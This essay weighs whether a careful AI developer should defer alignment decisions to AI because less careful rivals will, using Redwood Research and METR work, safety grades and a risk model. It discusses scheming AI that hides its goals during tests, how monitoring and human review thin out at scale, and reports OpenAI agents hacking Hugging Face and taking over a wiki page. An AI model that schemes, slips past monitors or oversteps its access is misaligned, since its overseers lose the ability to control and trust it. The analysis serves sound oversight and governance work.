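# Should a careful AI developer hand alignment decisions to AI because less careful rivals will?

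## What deferring to AI means and how the argument from rivals runs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI systems, and they increasingly use those systems to help build the next ones. Part of this work is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations nobody tested beforehand. Until now, people have had the final say over which alignment research is worth doing, whether its results hold up, and whether a new model is safe enough to use. Deferring to AI means giving AI systems the final say. They then do the safety research and judge it, set the strategy and build their own successors, and no human can check the results.

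Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, explains the idea at length. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that might be hostile. In their account, the AI takes over virtually all the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, and it makes the strategic decisions. It also manages exogenous risk, meaning danger to the world from outside the developer's own project. Here that is mainly rivals' AI, though their list also includes foreign adversaries and terrorists who misuse AI.

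If deference goes well, the AI still takes orders from some group of people, tells them the truth and lets them change its instructions. Humans also keep the long-run choices, such as how to govern the Earth, so the surrender is not meant to be permanent. But people lose the ability to tell for themselves whether the AI's work in the meantime is any good.

### How deferring differs from using AI under human checks

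A developer can use a lot of AI labour without deferring to AI. It can plan for the possibility that its model is hostile by restricting what the model can access and having people and weaker, more trusted AIs inspect its output. Even a hostile model would then struggle to do serious harm. Researchers call this approach control. Redwood Research says a developer fully defers when it uses and trusts the AI for everything and no longer has control, so that it would be in serious trouble if the AI were badly misaligned.

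Both conditions come in degrees. Under partial deference, the developer defers on some tasks while humans still check or decide others. For example, it might let the AI run research that nobody can follow in detail, but still decide for itself when to train a stronger model. Redwood expects partial deference to matter well before anyone defers fully. The handoff is the point at which a developer starts deferring fully or almost fully.

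People inside a company may find it hard to see when they have deferred to AI. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, separates handing off trust from handing off decisions. A programmer hands off trust by letting an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant security holes unnoticed. The programmer starts handing off decisions when they accept whatever design the AI suggests. The draft compares the large-scale version to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour. In a comment on the draft, Greenblatt equated his notion of deference with roughly 100% decision handoff, at least for safety work at an AI company. So a company where a human signs every important decision may still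 have deferred, if that human always approves what the AI proposes.

Another commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* doubted that anyone will ever make a choice that feels clearly like handing off trust. That seems right to me about how companies work, and it is a problem for reviewers, because most of a handoff may already have happened in small steps by the time it comes up for approval.

### Why a developer would consider it

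Speed is the main reason. Redwood Research suggests that AIs no cleverer than top human experts might still run more than thirty times faster than people. Human checking removes most of that gain. Suppose a safety project takes a human team 100 days, including 20 days of checking the results. An AI that works thirty times faster does the other 80 days' work in under three days. A developer that skips the checking is then finished, but one that keeps it needs another 20 days, so its project runs only about 4.4 times faster than the human team's. With an AI 500 times faster, the speedup rises only to about 5. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain on the whole.

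The example optimistically assumes that 20 days is enough for human checkers, but much of the work has no quick test. Human experts already disagree on questions such as whether a safety case for a more capable successor is sound, or whether the company should spend its next month on research or on diplomacy, and checking an AI's answer could take about as long as working it out. Redwood Research also expects control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore advise deferring, if at all, to AIs only a little above the minimum ability the job requires, since more capable AIs are more likely to deceive their developers and harder to catch doing so.

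When a careful developer hands alignment decisions to AI, the main risk is scheming. A scheming AI hides its own goals and behaves well in tests so that it can pursue those goals later.

An AI with no hidden goals can also fail, either by judging poorly on questions that experiments can't settle or by not really trying on work that nobody can grade. Redwood Research attributes somewhat more of the risk on the default path to these failures than to scheming. For a developer that works hard at safety and has months of lead time, it expects scheming to account for most of the risk that remains. The argument from rivals is meant for this kind of developer.

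### The argument, premise by premise

The dilemma behind the argument is older than the literature on handoffs. Holden Karnofsky (2022) called it the deployment problem in *Racing through a minefield*, which compares AI developers to racers in a minefield where one mine could kill them all. A developer is close to building extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. If it races ahead, it may cause a global catastrophe. If it moves slowly, someone less cautious may build and deploy the same thing first. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, others may still be developing dangerous ones.

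The argument from rivals turns this dilemma into advice for a careful developer, one with better models and stronger checks than its competitors:

1. Rivals will hand off to their own AI systems.
2. Their models are worse than the careful developer's, and their checks are weaker.
3. The careful developer's refusal will not change this.
4. So its refusal lowers no one's risk.
5. So it should defer.

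The argument is weak at steps 4 and 5. Even if the first three premises are true, the careful developer's own handoff might put a scheming AI in charge of a leading laboratory, and refusing avoids adding that risk to the risk from the rivals' handoff. Step 4 therefore follows only if the rivals' handoff is certain to end in catastrophe, the careful developer's handoff carries no risk, or that handoff reduces the danger from the rivals. Step 5 also has a gap, because if refusing and deferring are equally good, the developer is permitted to defer but has no reason to prefer it.

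The strength of the argument also depends heavily on what the developer would do instead. It might refuse the handoff and keep training stronger models. Redwood Research thinks this is a bad option, because scaling up already brings most of the danger, and the company gives up the AI's help on the safety questions that are hardest to check. Alternatively, the developer might hold its models at a level people can still supervise and put large amounts of supervised AI labour into safety, or it might stop. The argument is strongest for a company that keeps scaling, and much weaker for one that uses the time to make a later handoff safer.

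### Three versions that people run together

The "no difference" version stays closest to the numbered steps: refusal achieves nothing, because someone else will hand off regardless. The slow horn of Karnofsky's dilemma, in which caution amounts to waiting for somebody less cautious, is an argument of this kind. This version is the weakest, because it fails if refusal has any effect on anyone's risk, and because at best it shows that handing off is no worse than refusing. People can also easily slip from predicting a handoff to endorsing one. Greenblatt commented under *Types of Handoff to AIs* that handing off trust could well be a good idea even with a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives are worse. A reply objected that a handoff does not become reasonable merely because it will probably happen. The reply added that the two sides did not differ much in substance,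 which is fair, because Greenblatt was comparing a handoff with the alternatives, not arguing from its inevitability.

That comparison belongs to the "better us than them" version of the argument, in which it matters a great deal who hands off first. According to a footnote in the Redwood Research essay, even if deferring is unlikely to go well, a developer might think that the next actor's prospects are very likely "strictly worse" than its own. Greenblatt and Stastny conclude from this that a developer should defer once its best guess is that deferring beats the alternatives, and that as time runs out it may reach that point while the danger is still extreme. With little enough time left, they write, it could make sense to defer as a last resort even to AIs that are probably scheming.

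This version works only if going first changes what comes after. Suppose the careful developer hands off in March with a 20% chance of disaster, and the rival hands off in April with a 60% chance, as it would have anyway. The world then faces both risks, when the 20% risk was supposed to replace the 60% one. People who say "better us than them" usually assume that the race has a single winner, which is a factual claim that may be false.

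The "we need the AI's help" version supplies the missing step by claiming that only AI labour, working faster than people can check it, can deal with the danger from rivals in time, whether by spreading safety methods, striking agreements or slowing the rivals down. Redwood Research defines a successful handoff as one in which the AIs stay aligned and also handle external risks as they arise, which by default means staying ahead of rival actors. The essay even allows that pushing capabilities past the level at which the developer can be confident of the AI's alignment might sometimes lower overall risk, if that is the only way to slow others down soon enough. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives a similar reason for handing off trust. If the world is in an arms race and on the brink of war, putting AIs in charge of research and of diplomatic and military strategy might be the best option left,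 since they are more capable than the people they replace.

This is the most serious version because it gives the careful developer a positive reason to act, rather than relying on refusal being pointless. It also carries the heaviest burden of proof, since its defender has to show that the AI could remove the danger from rivals before their own handoff goes wrong, and that the same AI working under human checks could not do enough. People often skip this last step, as though the only alternative to deferring were doing without AI. Greenblatt and Stastny do consider supervised AI. They want huge amounts of its labour to go into preparing the handoff, and they would start with partial deference where humans can still fill the gaps.

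Karnofsky also mostly makes this version of the argument. He divides developers into cautious and incautious ones, and hopes the cautious ones can together stop the others from deploying misaligned AI, or stop that AI from causing a catastrophe. Powerful AI could help them do this, and if they abstained from AI development entirely, the incautious developers would probably end up with the stronger systems. But he would have a cautious developer deploy only systems that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and then do so with urgency, so his argument doesn't support a handoff to an AI whose safety is in serious doubt. He also lists deals between companies, careful sharing of information and worldwide monitoring of dangerous projects as ways to help.

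Karnofsky's later remarks bear on the third premise. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, after joining Anthropic, he rejected the common view that every developer wants to slow down and races only because the others do. If he is right, one company's restraint will influence its rivals less than the minefield picture suggests, which supports the argument. But a company that says its rivals leave it no choice should then also expect some doubt about whether it wanted to slow down.

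### What its best-known defenders would rather do

Greenblatt's support for a rushed handoff is narrower than the argument from rivals needs. In the Redwood Research essay he calls it "likely our best available strategy, though I won't argue for this here", but only when developers are in a great hurry, cannot gain more time, and defer to AIs just above the minimum ability. He describes the risks of such a handoff as huge and says that gaining more time for safety work would be highly preferable. Most of the essay is about how to make deference go better, and it largely assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. A company therefore can't cite it as an argument for deferring under pressure, because Greenblatt states that premise without defending it.

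Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers recommend rather than predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The extra ten years would allow much of the checking that a rushed handoff skips. One developer cannot bring about such a delay alone, but it can argue for one and be honest about whether it has tried. Anyone who makes the argument from rivals is claiming, among other things, that this extra time is unobtainable.

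### The questions a decision-maker has to answer

The facts about rivals come first, because the argument applies only if rivals are close to a handoff. Each later question depends on the answer to the one before it.

1. Will rivals in fact hand off, how soon, and are their models and checks really worse?
2. Counting the danger of its own handoff as well as the danger from rivals, does the careful developer lower the total risk by deferring?
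3. By what means could its AI reduce the danger from rivals, and would they work in time?
4. Would its handoff lead rivals to hand off sooner than they otherwise would?
5. What could a refusal change, through the example it sets, the agreements it makes possible or the safety research the developer shares?
6. If someone else is certain to do the thing anyway, does that excuse doing it?
7. How can a company that stands to gain from deferring keep that interest from settling the answer?

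## Whether rivals will defer, and with weaker checks

The argument from rivals depends on four predictions about other companies all being true: they will hand over judgment and not only coding, they will do it soon, their models will be worse than the careful developer's, and their checks will be weaker. If a rival lets AI write all its code while people still decide which results to trust, it has not deferred. If a rival hands off judgment in 2031, the careful developer has years to find a better option than going first.

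### How much judgment developers have handed over

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which gives unusually detailed estimates of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic describes Claude as leading, a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task.

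By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or AL4. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and building, testing and deploying a fix, all without human involvement.

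Anthropic compiled this prototype index itself, from internal work records that include Slack messages. For a reviewer, the bigger limitation is that the index measures work but not authority. The 26% of work that Claude leads would be the same figure whether Claude was repairing training code or judging whether a safety test is sound. AL4 could also cover both a supervisor who reads every result and one who approves them unread.

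OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI adds that it could also do alignment research, so meeting the target would bring the company close to having to choose whether to hand alignment decisions to AI.

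OpenAI says that, for now, people choose the research priorities and which results to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. Its usage data fit that account. The company sorted the output of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, but as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that number measures work given to agents, not researchers replaced.

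OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures are self-reported as well, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. They exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish, and deferring to AI is dangerous on tasks whose success is hard to establish.

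There is some evidence that AI's judgment is improving along with its coding. According to gentic.news's summary, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the next step a person chose in a research session with the one a model would have chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic still considered people better at choosing which problems matter and noticing dead ends. But once a model's suggestions are usually better, a busy researcher has a reason to accept them by default, so a company could hand over judgment without anyone proposing it. The comparison can't show that AI is ready to judge alignment work, because a bad research step usually shows up in later results and a bad safety argument may not.

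Both sets of figures come from companies that may well see themselves as the careful ones. There is much less evidence on Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic, when it released its index, urged other leading developers to publish similar measurements, which suggests that this was not yet standard practice. Outside reviewers have also concentrated on the same two companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the threats they may pose, mostly covers Anthropic and OpenAI in the assessments in its *Featured Research*.

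Other developers with similar tools probably use them in similar ways. This assumption is fairly safe for coding but weaker for judgment, because how far a company trusts its AI depends on its management and appetite for risk as well as its tools.

### How soon a handoff might come

METR has also produced the best outside evidence on timing. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team examined results from released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident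 that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

The estimate is rough. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica notes that the result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that its newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

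Readers also have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers.

A company can double its pace while people still make every important decision, so METR's headline number doesn't measure how much the company has handed over to AI. The accounts Anthropic's staff gave of their work are more relevant. They told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the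 study, and METR was not confident in that conclusion.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing on his own behalf, argues that if the newer code is as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one.

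The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario of a ten-year delay, places the start of the dangerous period at roughly a threefold speedup of research labour. According to the roadmap, AI from that point on is capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern and also very useful for safety work. If Kwa's estimate is right, at least one developer is already well on the way to that speedup, although a handoff would come later.

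The published numbers in Anthropic's index give little basis for predicting the date of a handoff. Suppose the share of work led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in six months. Linear growth would bring it to 100% in early 2028, while growth by the same factor each month would do so before the end of 2026. Both projections fit the two data points perfectly, so the data can't show which is right. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising, so neither date would mark a handoff.

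Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. The same post suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without human help, less than a year away. Experts at the July 2025 workshop behind CSET's *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was. Most of the evidence above came after that workshop, and the views of those who expected slower progress now look harder to defend.

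So a handoff by some developer within two years is plausible, and a company would be unwise to plan on having much longer. But the argument holds only if rivals will hand off before the careful developer could make its own handoff much safer. The careful developer should decide differently if a rival is two months from a handoff than if it is eighteen months away, and public evidence isn't enough to determine which is the case.

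### Whether rivals' models are worse

The leading models are close together on public rankings. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from Arena, a leaderboard where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Alibaba followed with 1,449 and DeepSeek with 1,424.

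Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. If two models are *d* points apart, the higher-rated one should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI therefore means voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek raises that to about 61%. These differences are real, but a 53% preference is weak evidence that handing alignment decisions to one model would be safe and handing them to the other would be reckless.

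Stanford HAI also reports that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3.3% behind the best closed one, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The gap was still small enough that a handoff might not stay limited to a few large companies.

First place also changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Suppose a company has the best model today and plans to spend six months preparing a careful handoff. At that rate, first place would change three or four times before the company finished, so its rivals' models may no longer be worse than its own when it carries out the plan.

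Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, which matter most here. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Other developers may have unreleased models too. Executives can see their own company's unreleased models but only their rivals' public ones, so if they compare the two, they will tend to overestimate their company's lead.

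Faster research could make leads last longer. If AI doubles the leader's pace of research but not a rival's, the gap grows. But if the methods spread through departing staff, published work or theft, the rival speeds up too and the gap may not grow. Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests it thinks such information would help its competitors. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger, and a company that relies on a lasting lead should say which it expects and why.

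In a handoff, it matters whether a model is scheming and how good its work is on questions nobody can check. Even a reliable ranking would not show either, because voters on Arena choose the answer they like and the benchmarks in METR's study mostly test tasks with clear answers.

More capable models may be worse in this respect. Redwood Research expects less capable AIs to be easier to oversee and easier to train to really try on hard-to-check work, as long as they are about as capable as human experts. A rival six months behind would reach the minimum ability for a handoff six months later, with a model roughly as capable as the careful developer's was at that stage. Its handoff would be more dangerous only if its checks were weaker, because it trained the model with less care or skipped the tests.

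### Whether rivals' checks are weaker

Here the evidence does separate some companies from others. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public data and information from the companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) lists most of the grades, which the table shows beside the Arena ratings.

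| Developer | Arena rating, March 2026 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | C+ |
| xAI | 1,495 | F |
| Google | 1,494 | C |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | C |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | F |

Meta received a D+ and the French company Mistral an F. xAI comes closest to the careless rival in the argument, because its safety grade was failing and its model was almost level with the leader's. Its example counts against the expectation that careless developers will be behind.

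The difference between a C+ and an F is probably meaningful, but it would be hard to defend a handoff based on the difference between a C+ and a C. The grades also depend partly on disclosure. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders had less information about them. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit the way it develops models. A company that discloses nothing may still have good internal checks, though outsiders have no reason to assume so.

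Existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, is the most relevant of the six areas to a handoff. The graders considered all nine companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". So even if the careful developer has the best overall grade, it can't cite this index as evidence that its checks are good enough to hand off safely.

Published safety policies are also a less reliable guide than they were. According to Min, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had said they would stop development. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as saying that the four were "moving the goalposts". The four include the three companies with the best grades. A careful developer comparing its policy with its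 rivals' should therefore use the current texts and ask how likely its own policy is to still be in force at the handoff.

Anthropic's monitoring is an example of the checks at the company with the best grade. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 went to people.

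This is far more monitoring than most companies have described in public, and it could catch a lot. But people see only about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and automated systems choose which ones. If those systems miss a kind of misbehaviour, people may never see it. With so many agents at work, people could hardly review a much larger share, so even a company with strong checks already relies on machines to do most of them.

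Outside review has found weaknesses in Anthropic's safety case too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research risks in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because of its small sample and its framing, among other problems. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that the pace of research at the company had roughly doubled while AI was still mostly assisting.

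Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes. She believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. This is one person's interpretation, but it raises the question of who decides when any developer has crossed a written threshold.

Incidents during testing make a simple ranking of developers harder still. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it paused some of its training in response. Fortune reports that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI failed to disclose this. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had incidents during testing in 2026.

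These incidents show that a better safety grade did not stop a company's agents from overstepping their limits. They don't show which company has the weakest checks, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and admits to it. OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it disclosed six cases with that announcement, according to Reuters. A rival with no reported incidents might have safer models, or it might not be looking for such behaviour.

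Outsiders may soon be able to judge some of this better. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. The company has also published figures showing that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July, or 12% for research that AI carried out. Reuters reports that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Such figures would support a claim to have stronger checks only if rivals published figures calculated the same way.

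### How a company could hand off without deciding to

A rival may hand alignment decisions to AI without choosing to, though the argument from rivals treats the handoff as a choice. The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap, a self-described very rough draft, tentatively predicts that companies will train more capable models too quickly and, because they want to keep people in the loop, will be slow to hand off deliberately. The people will then become too slow to follow what the AI is doing, so the company will have handed off in practice, whatever its official policy.

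Anthropic already faces pressure in that direction. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that never had to wait could in principle finish the same session in a fifth of the time. The share of interactive AI sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* says that human code review has become the constraint on development at the company.

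Managers who want to go faster can remove these delays a few at a time. They might let agents make small changes without approval, then let a second AI review the larger ones, and later ask people to review only the cases the second AI flags as doubtful. Each step saves time, probably seems safe because the last one caused no trouble, and doesn't look like a decision to trust AI with the company's future.

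This kind of handoff is harder for a competitor to predict because there is no plan to leak and no date to forecast. The company's own executives may sincerely deny that it is happening. An observer can estimate how much code a rival's AI writes, but would struggle to learn whether the people who approve the work still understand it.

An unplanned handoff is also harder to respond to. Governments and companies can negotiate over a planned one, and a careful developer can offer to wait if its rival waits, but neither helps much when the rival doesn't believe it is handing off decisions. Two companies that wanted to promise each other not to defer would first have to agree on what counts as deferring. They could, for example, set a minimum share of safety decisions that people must review in full. Each would then need a way to check that the other was complying.

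If the prediction is right, rivals' checks are more likely to be weak, because a company that drifts into a handoff never runs the tests that would precede a planned one. By then its AI may also be well beyond the minimum ability needed for a handoff, which makes scheming a greater danger. The roadmap predicts that a gradual shift of responsibility will be riskier than a well-planned one, and it advises companies to measure when they are approaching the relevant thresholds.

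But the prediction covers AI companies in general, including careful ones. A developer that worries about its rivals' drift may be drifting just as fast. Evidence about its own practices is much easier to get than evidence about anyone else's, so a reviewer should start with that.

### What evidence a reviewer should ask for

The claim that rivals have weaker checks is well supported for some, such as xAI and DeepSeek, but poorly supported for the companies with the best grades. The claim that rivals have worse models is the weakest of the four, because the gaps are small and short-lived and the rankings don't measure fitness for a handoff. Developers are clearly moving towards handing over judgment to AI and could do so soon, but the evidence for both claims comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

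The four claims can be combined only if they are true of the same rival, and the public record does not establish all four for any one developer. If Anthropic is the careful developer and OpenAI the rival, there is good evidence of a move towards automated research, but the gap in checks is one step on a grading scale. If xAI is the rival, the gap in checks is large, but its model was nearly level in March and there is little evidence of how far it lets AI make research decisions.

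A reviewer should therefore ask the company to name the rival it fears, and to provide:

- an estimate of when that rival will hand off, as a range of dates with reasons, and an account of what the careful developer could finish before the earliest of them;
- a list of the decisions that the rival's AI already makes without human review, separating safety judgments from coding;
- a comparison of models that allows for the rival's unreleased ones and tests hard-to-check safety work;
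- results from tests in which someone planted misbehaviour to see whether each company's monitoring would catch it, or an admission that no such results exist for the rival;
- the same information about the careful developer itself, including how many of the AI's safety judgments people overturned in the past three months and how many they approved without being able to follow the reasoning.

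## Comparing total risk when the careful developer defers and when it refuses

Suppose a reviewer has established that a named rival is close to a handoff and has weaker checks. The careful developer still has to work out whether the world would be in more danger if it deferred or if it refused. Five probabilities are enough for a first comparison:

- *a* is the chance that the careful developer's own handoff ends in catastrophe, such as a permanent takeover by AI.
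- *b* is the chance that the rival's handoff ends in catastrophe, if the rival hands off.
- *q*₀ is the chance that the rival hands off if the careful developer refuses.
- *q*₁ is the chance that the rival hands off if the careful developer defers.
- *k*, the neutralising chance, is the probability that a successful handoff by the careful developer removes the danger from the rival in time.

### The formula and a worked example

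If the careful developer refuses, a catastrophe requires the rival to hand off and its handoff to go wrong:

Risk of refusing = *q*₀ × *b*

If the careful developer defers, its own handoff can go wrong, which has probability *a*. Its handoff can also go well and a catastrophe can still follow, if the rival hands off anyway, the careful developer's AI fails to neutralise the danger in time, and the rival's handoff goes wrong:

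Risk of deferring = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*₁ × (1 − *k*) × *b*

This version treats the two failures as independent, meaning that news of one handoff failing would not change anyone's estimate for the other.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.5, and the rival is 90% likely to hand off regardless of what the careful developer does. Refusing then carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If *k* is 0, deferring carries a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 56%. Deferring therefore raises the total risk by 11 percentage points, even though the careful developer's handoff is less than half as risky as the rival's.

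If *k* is 0.5, the careful developer's AI halves the remaining danger from the rival, from 36 points to 18. The total risk from deferring is then 38%, seven points lower than from refusing. The two choices carry equal risk when *k* is about 0.31.

These results also depend on how the rival responds. Suppose refusing lowers the rival's chance of handing off to 0.7, while deferring leaves it at 0.9. Refusing then carries a total risk of only 35%. This modest influence on the rival nearly doubles what the careful developer's AI would have to achieve, raising the break-even value of *k* to about 0.58. Refusing might influence the rival through example or agreement, while deferring might make the rival hurry to hand off too.

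If the rival is equally likely to hand off whether the careful developer defers or refuses, the break-even point is the odds of the careful developer's own risk divided by the odds of the risk of refusing. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. In the example, they are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so the break-even point is 0.31. The table shows the break-even point for other values, with the rival's chance of handing off kept at 90%.

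| Careful developer's risk (*a*) | Break-even *k* if *b* = 0.3 | Break-even *k* if *b* = 0.5 | Break-even *k* if *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.81 | 0.26 |

Where the table shows "none", deferring is worse even if the careful developer's AI is certain to neutralise the rival. This happens whenever *a* is larger than *q*₀ × *b*. The developer should therefore compare its own risk with *q*₀ × *b*, not with *b* alone as "better us than them" suggests. For example, suppose a company's handoff carries a 40% risk and its rival's carries a 50% risk. If the rival has a 70% chance of handing off after the company refuses, refusing carries a 35% risk. Deferring carries at least 40%, however good the company's AI is at neutralising the rival, so refusing is the better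 choice even though the company's handoff is safer than the rival's.

The table also shows that a developer confident in its own AI and facing a very dangerous rival needs only a small chance of neutralising the danger to justify deferring. The case for deferring is strong at *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.8. But showing that these numbers are right is difficult, since the best grade any company received for existential safety does not support a figure like 5%.

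### When refusal lowers no one's risk

Coincidences aside, the "no difference" version of the argument is strictly true only if the rival is certain to hand off whatever happens, the careful developer's AI fails only in cases where the rival's would fail too, and *k* is 0.

With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.5, the total risk under these conditions is 50% whether the developer defers or refuses. The developer's own 20% risk adds nothing to the total, because the rival would have caused a catastrophe in all of those cases anyway. Deferring doesn't lower the total either, because the careful developer's AI never stops the rival.

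The second condition is about whether the two handoffs would fail for the same reason. If both companies train their models with the same method, and that method has an unnoticed flaw that produces scheming AI, both handoffs fail. But if one company's AI picks up a hidden goal from a badly designed training task that only that company used, the failure is independent of what happens at the rival and adds another way for disaster to occur.

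The term (1 − *a*) × *b* in the formula assumes that the two developers' AIs fail independently. To allow for shared failure, the term becomes the chance that the careful developer's AI works and the rival's would fail. This is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, if failures are independent, and 50% minus 20%, or 30%, if the rival's AI would fail whenever the careful developer's does. With the rival 90% likely to hand off and *k* at 0, this complete overlap lowers the total risk of deferring from 56% to 47%. It also lowers the break-even value of *k* from 0.31 to about 0.07.

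Real cases probably fall in between, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose the careful developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the careful developer's handoff has a 5% chance of failing and the rival's has a 20% chance. If it is hard, the chances are 35% and 80%. The averages are still 20% and 50%. But if the careful developer's handoff failed, that would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, and the estimated chance of the rival's failing would rise from 50% to about 73%. Here the total risk of deferring with *k* at 0 is 52%, and deferring and refusing are equally risky when *k* is about 0.22.

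There is a reasonable argument that the careful developer and its rival will mostly fail in the same cases. If the careful developer does everything the rival does and adds further checks, the rival would probably miss any problem that the careful developer misses. The argument is weaker when their models differ, because the careful developer's more capable model may scheme when the rival's weaker one would not.

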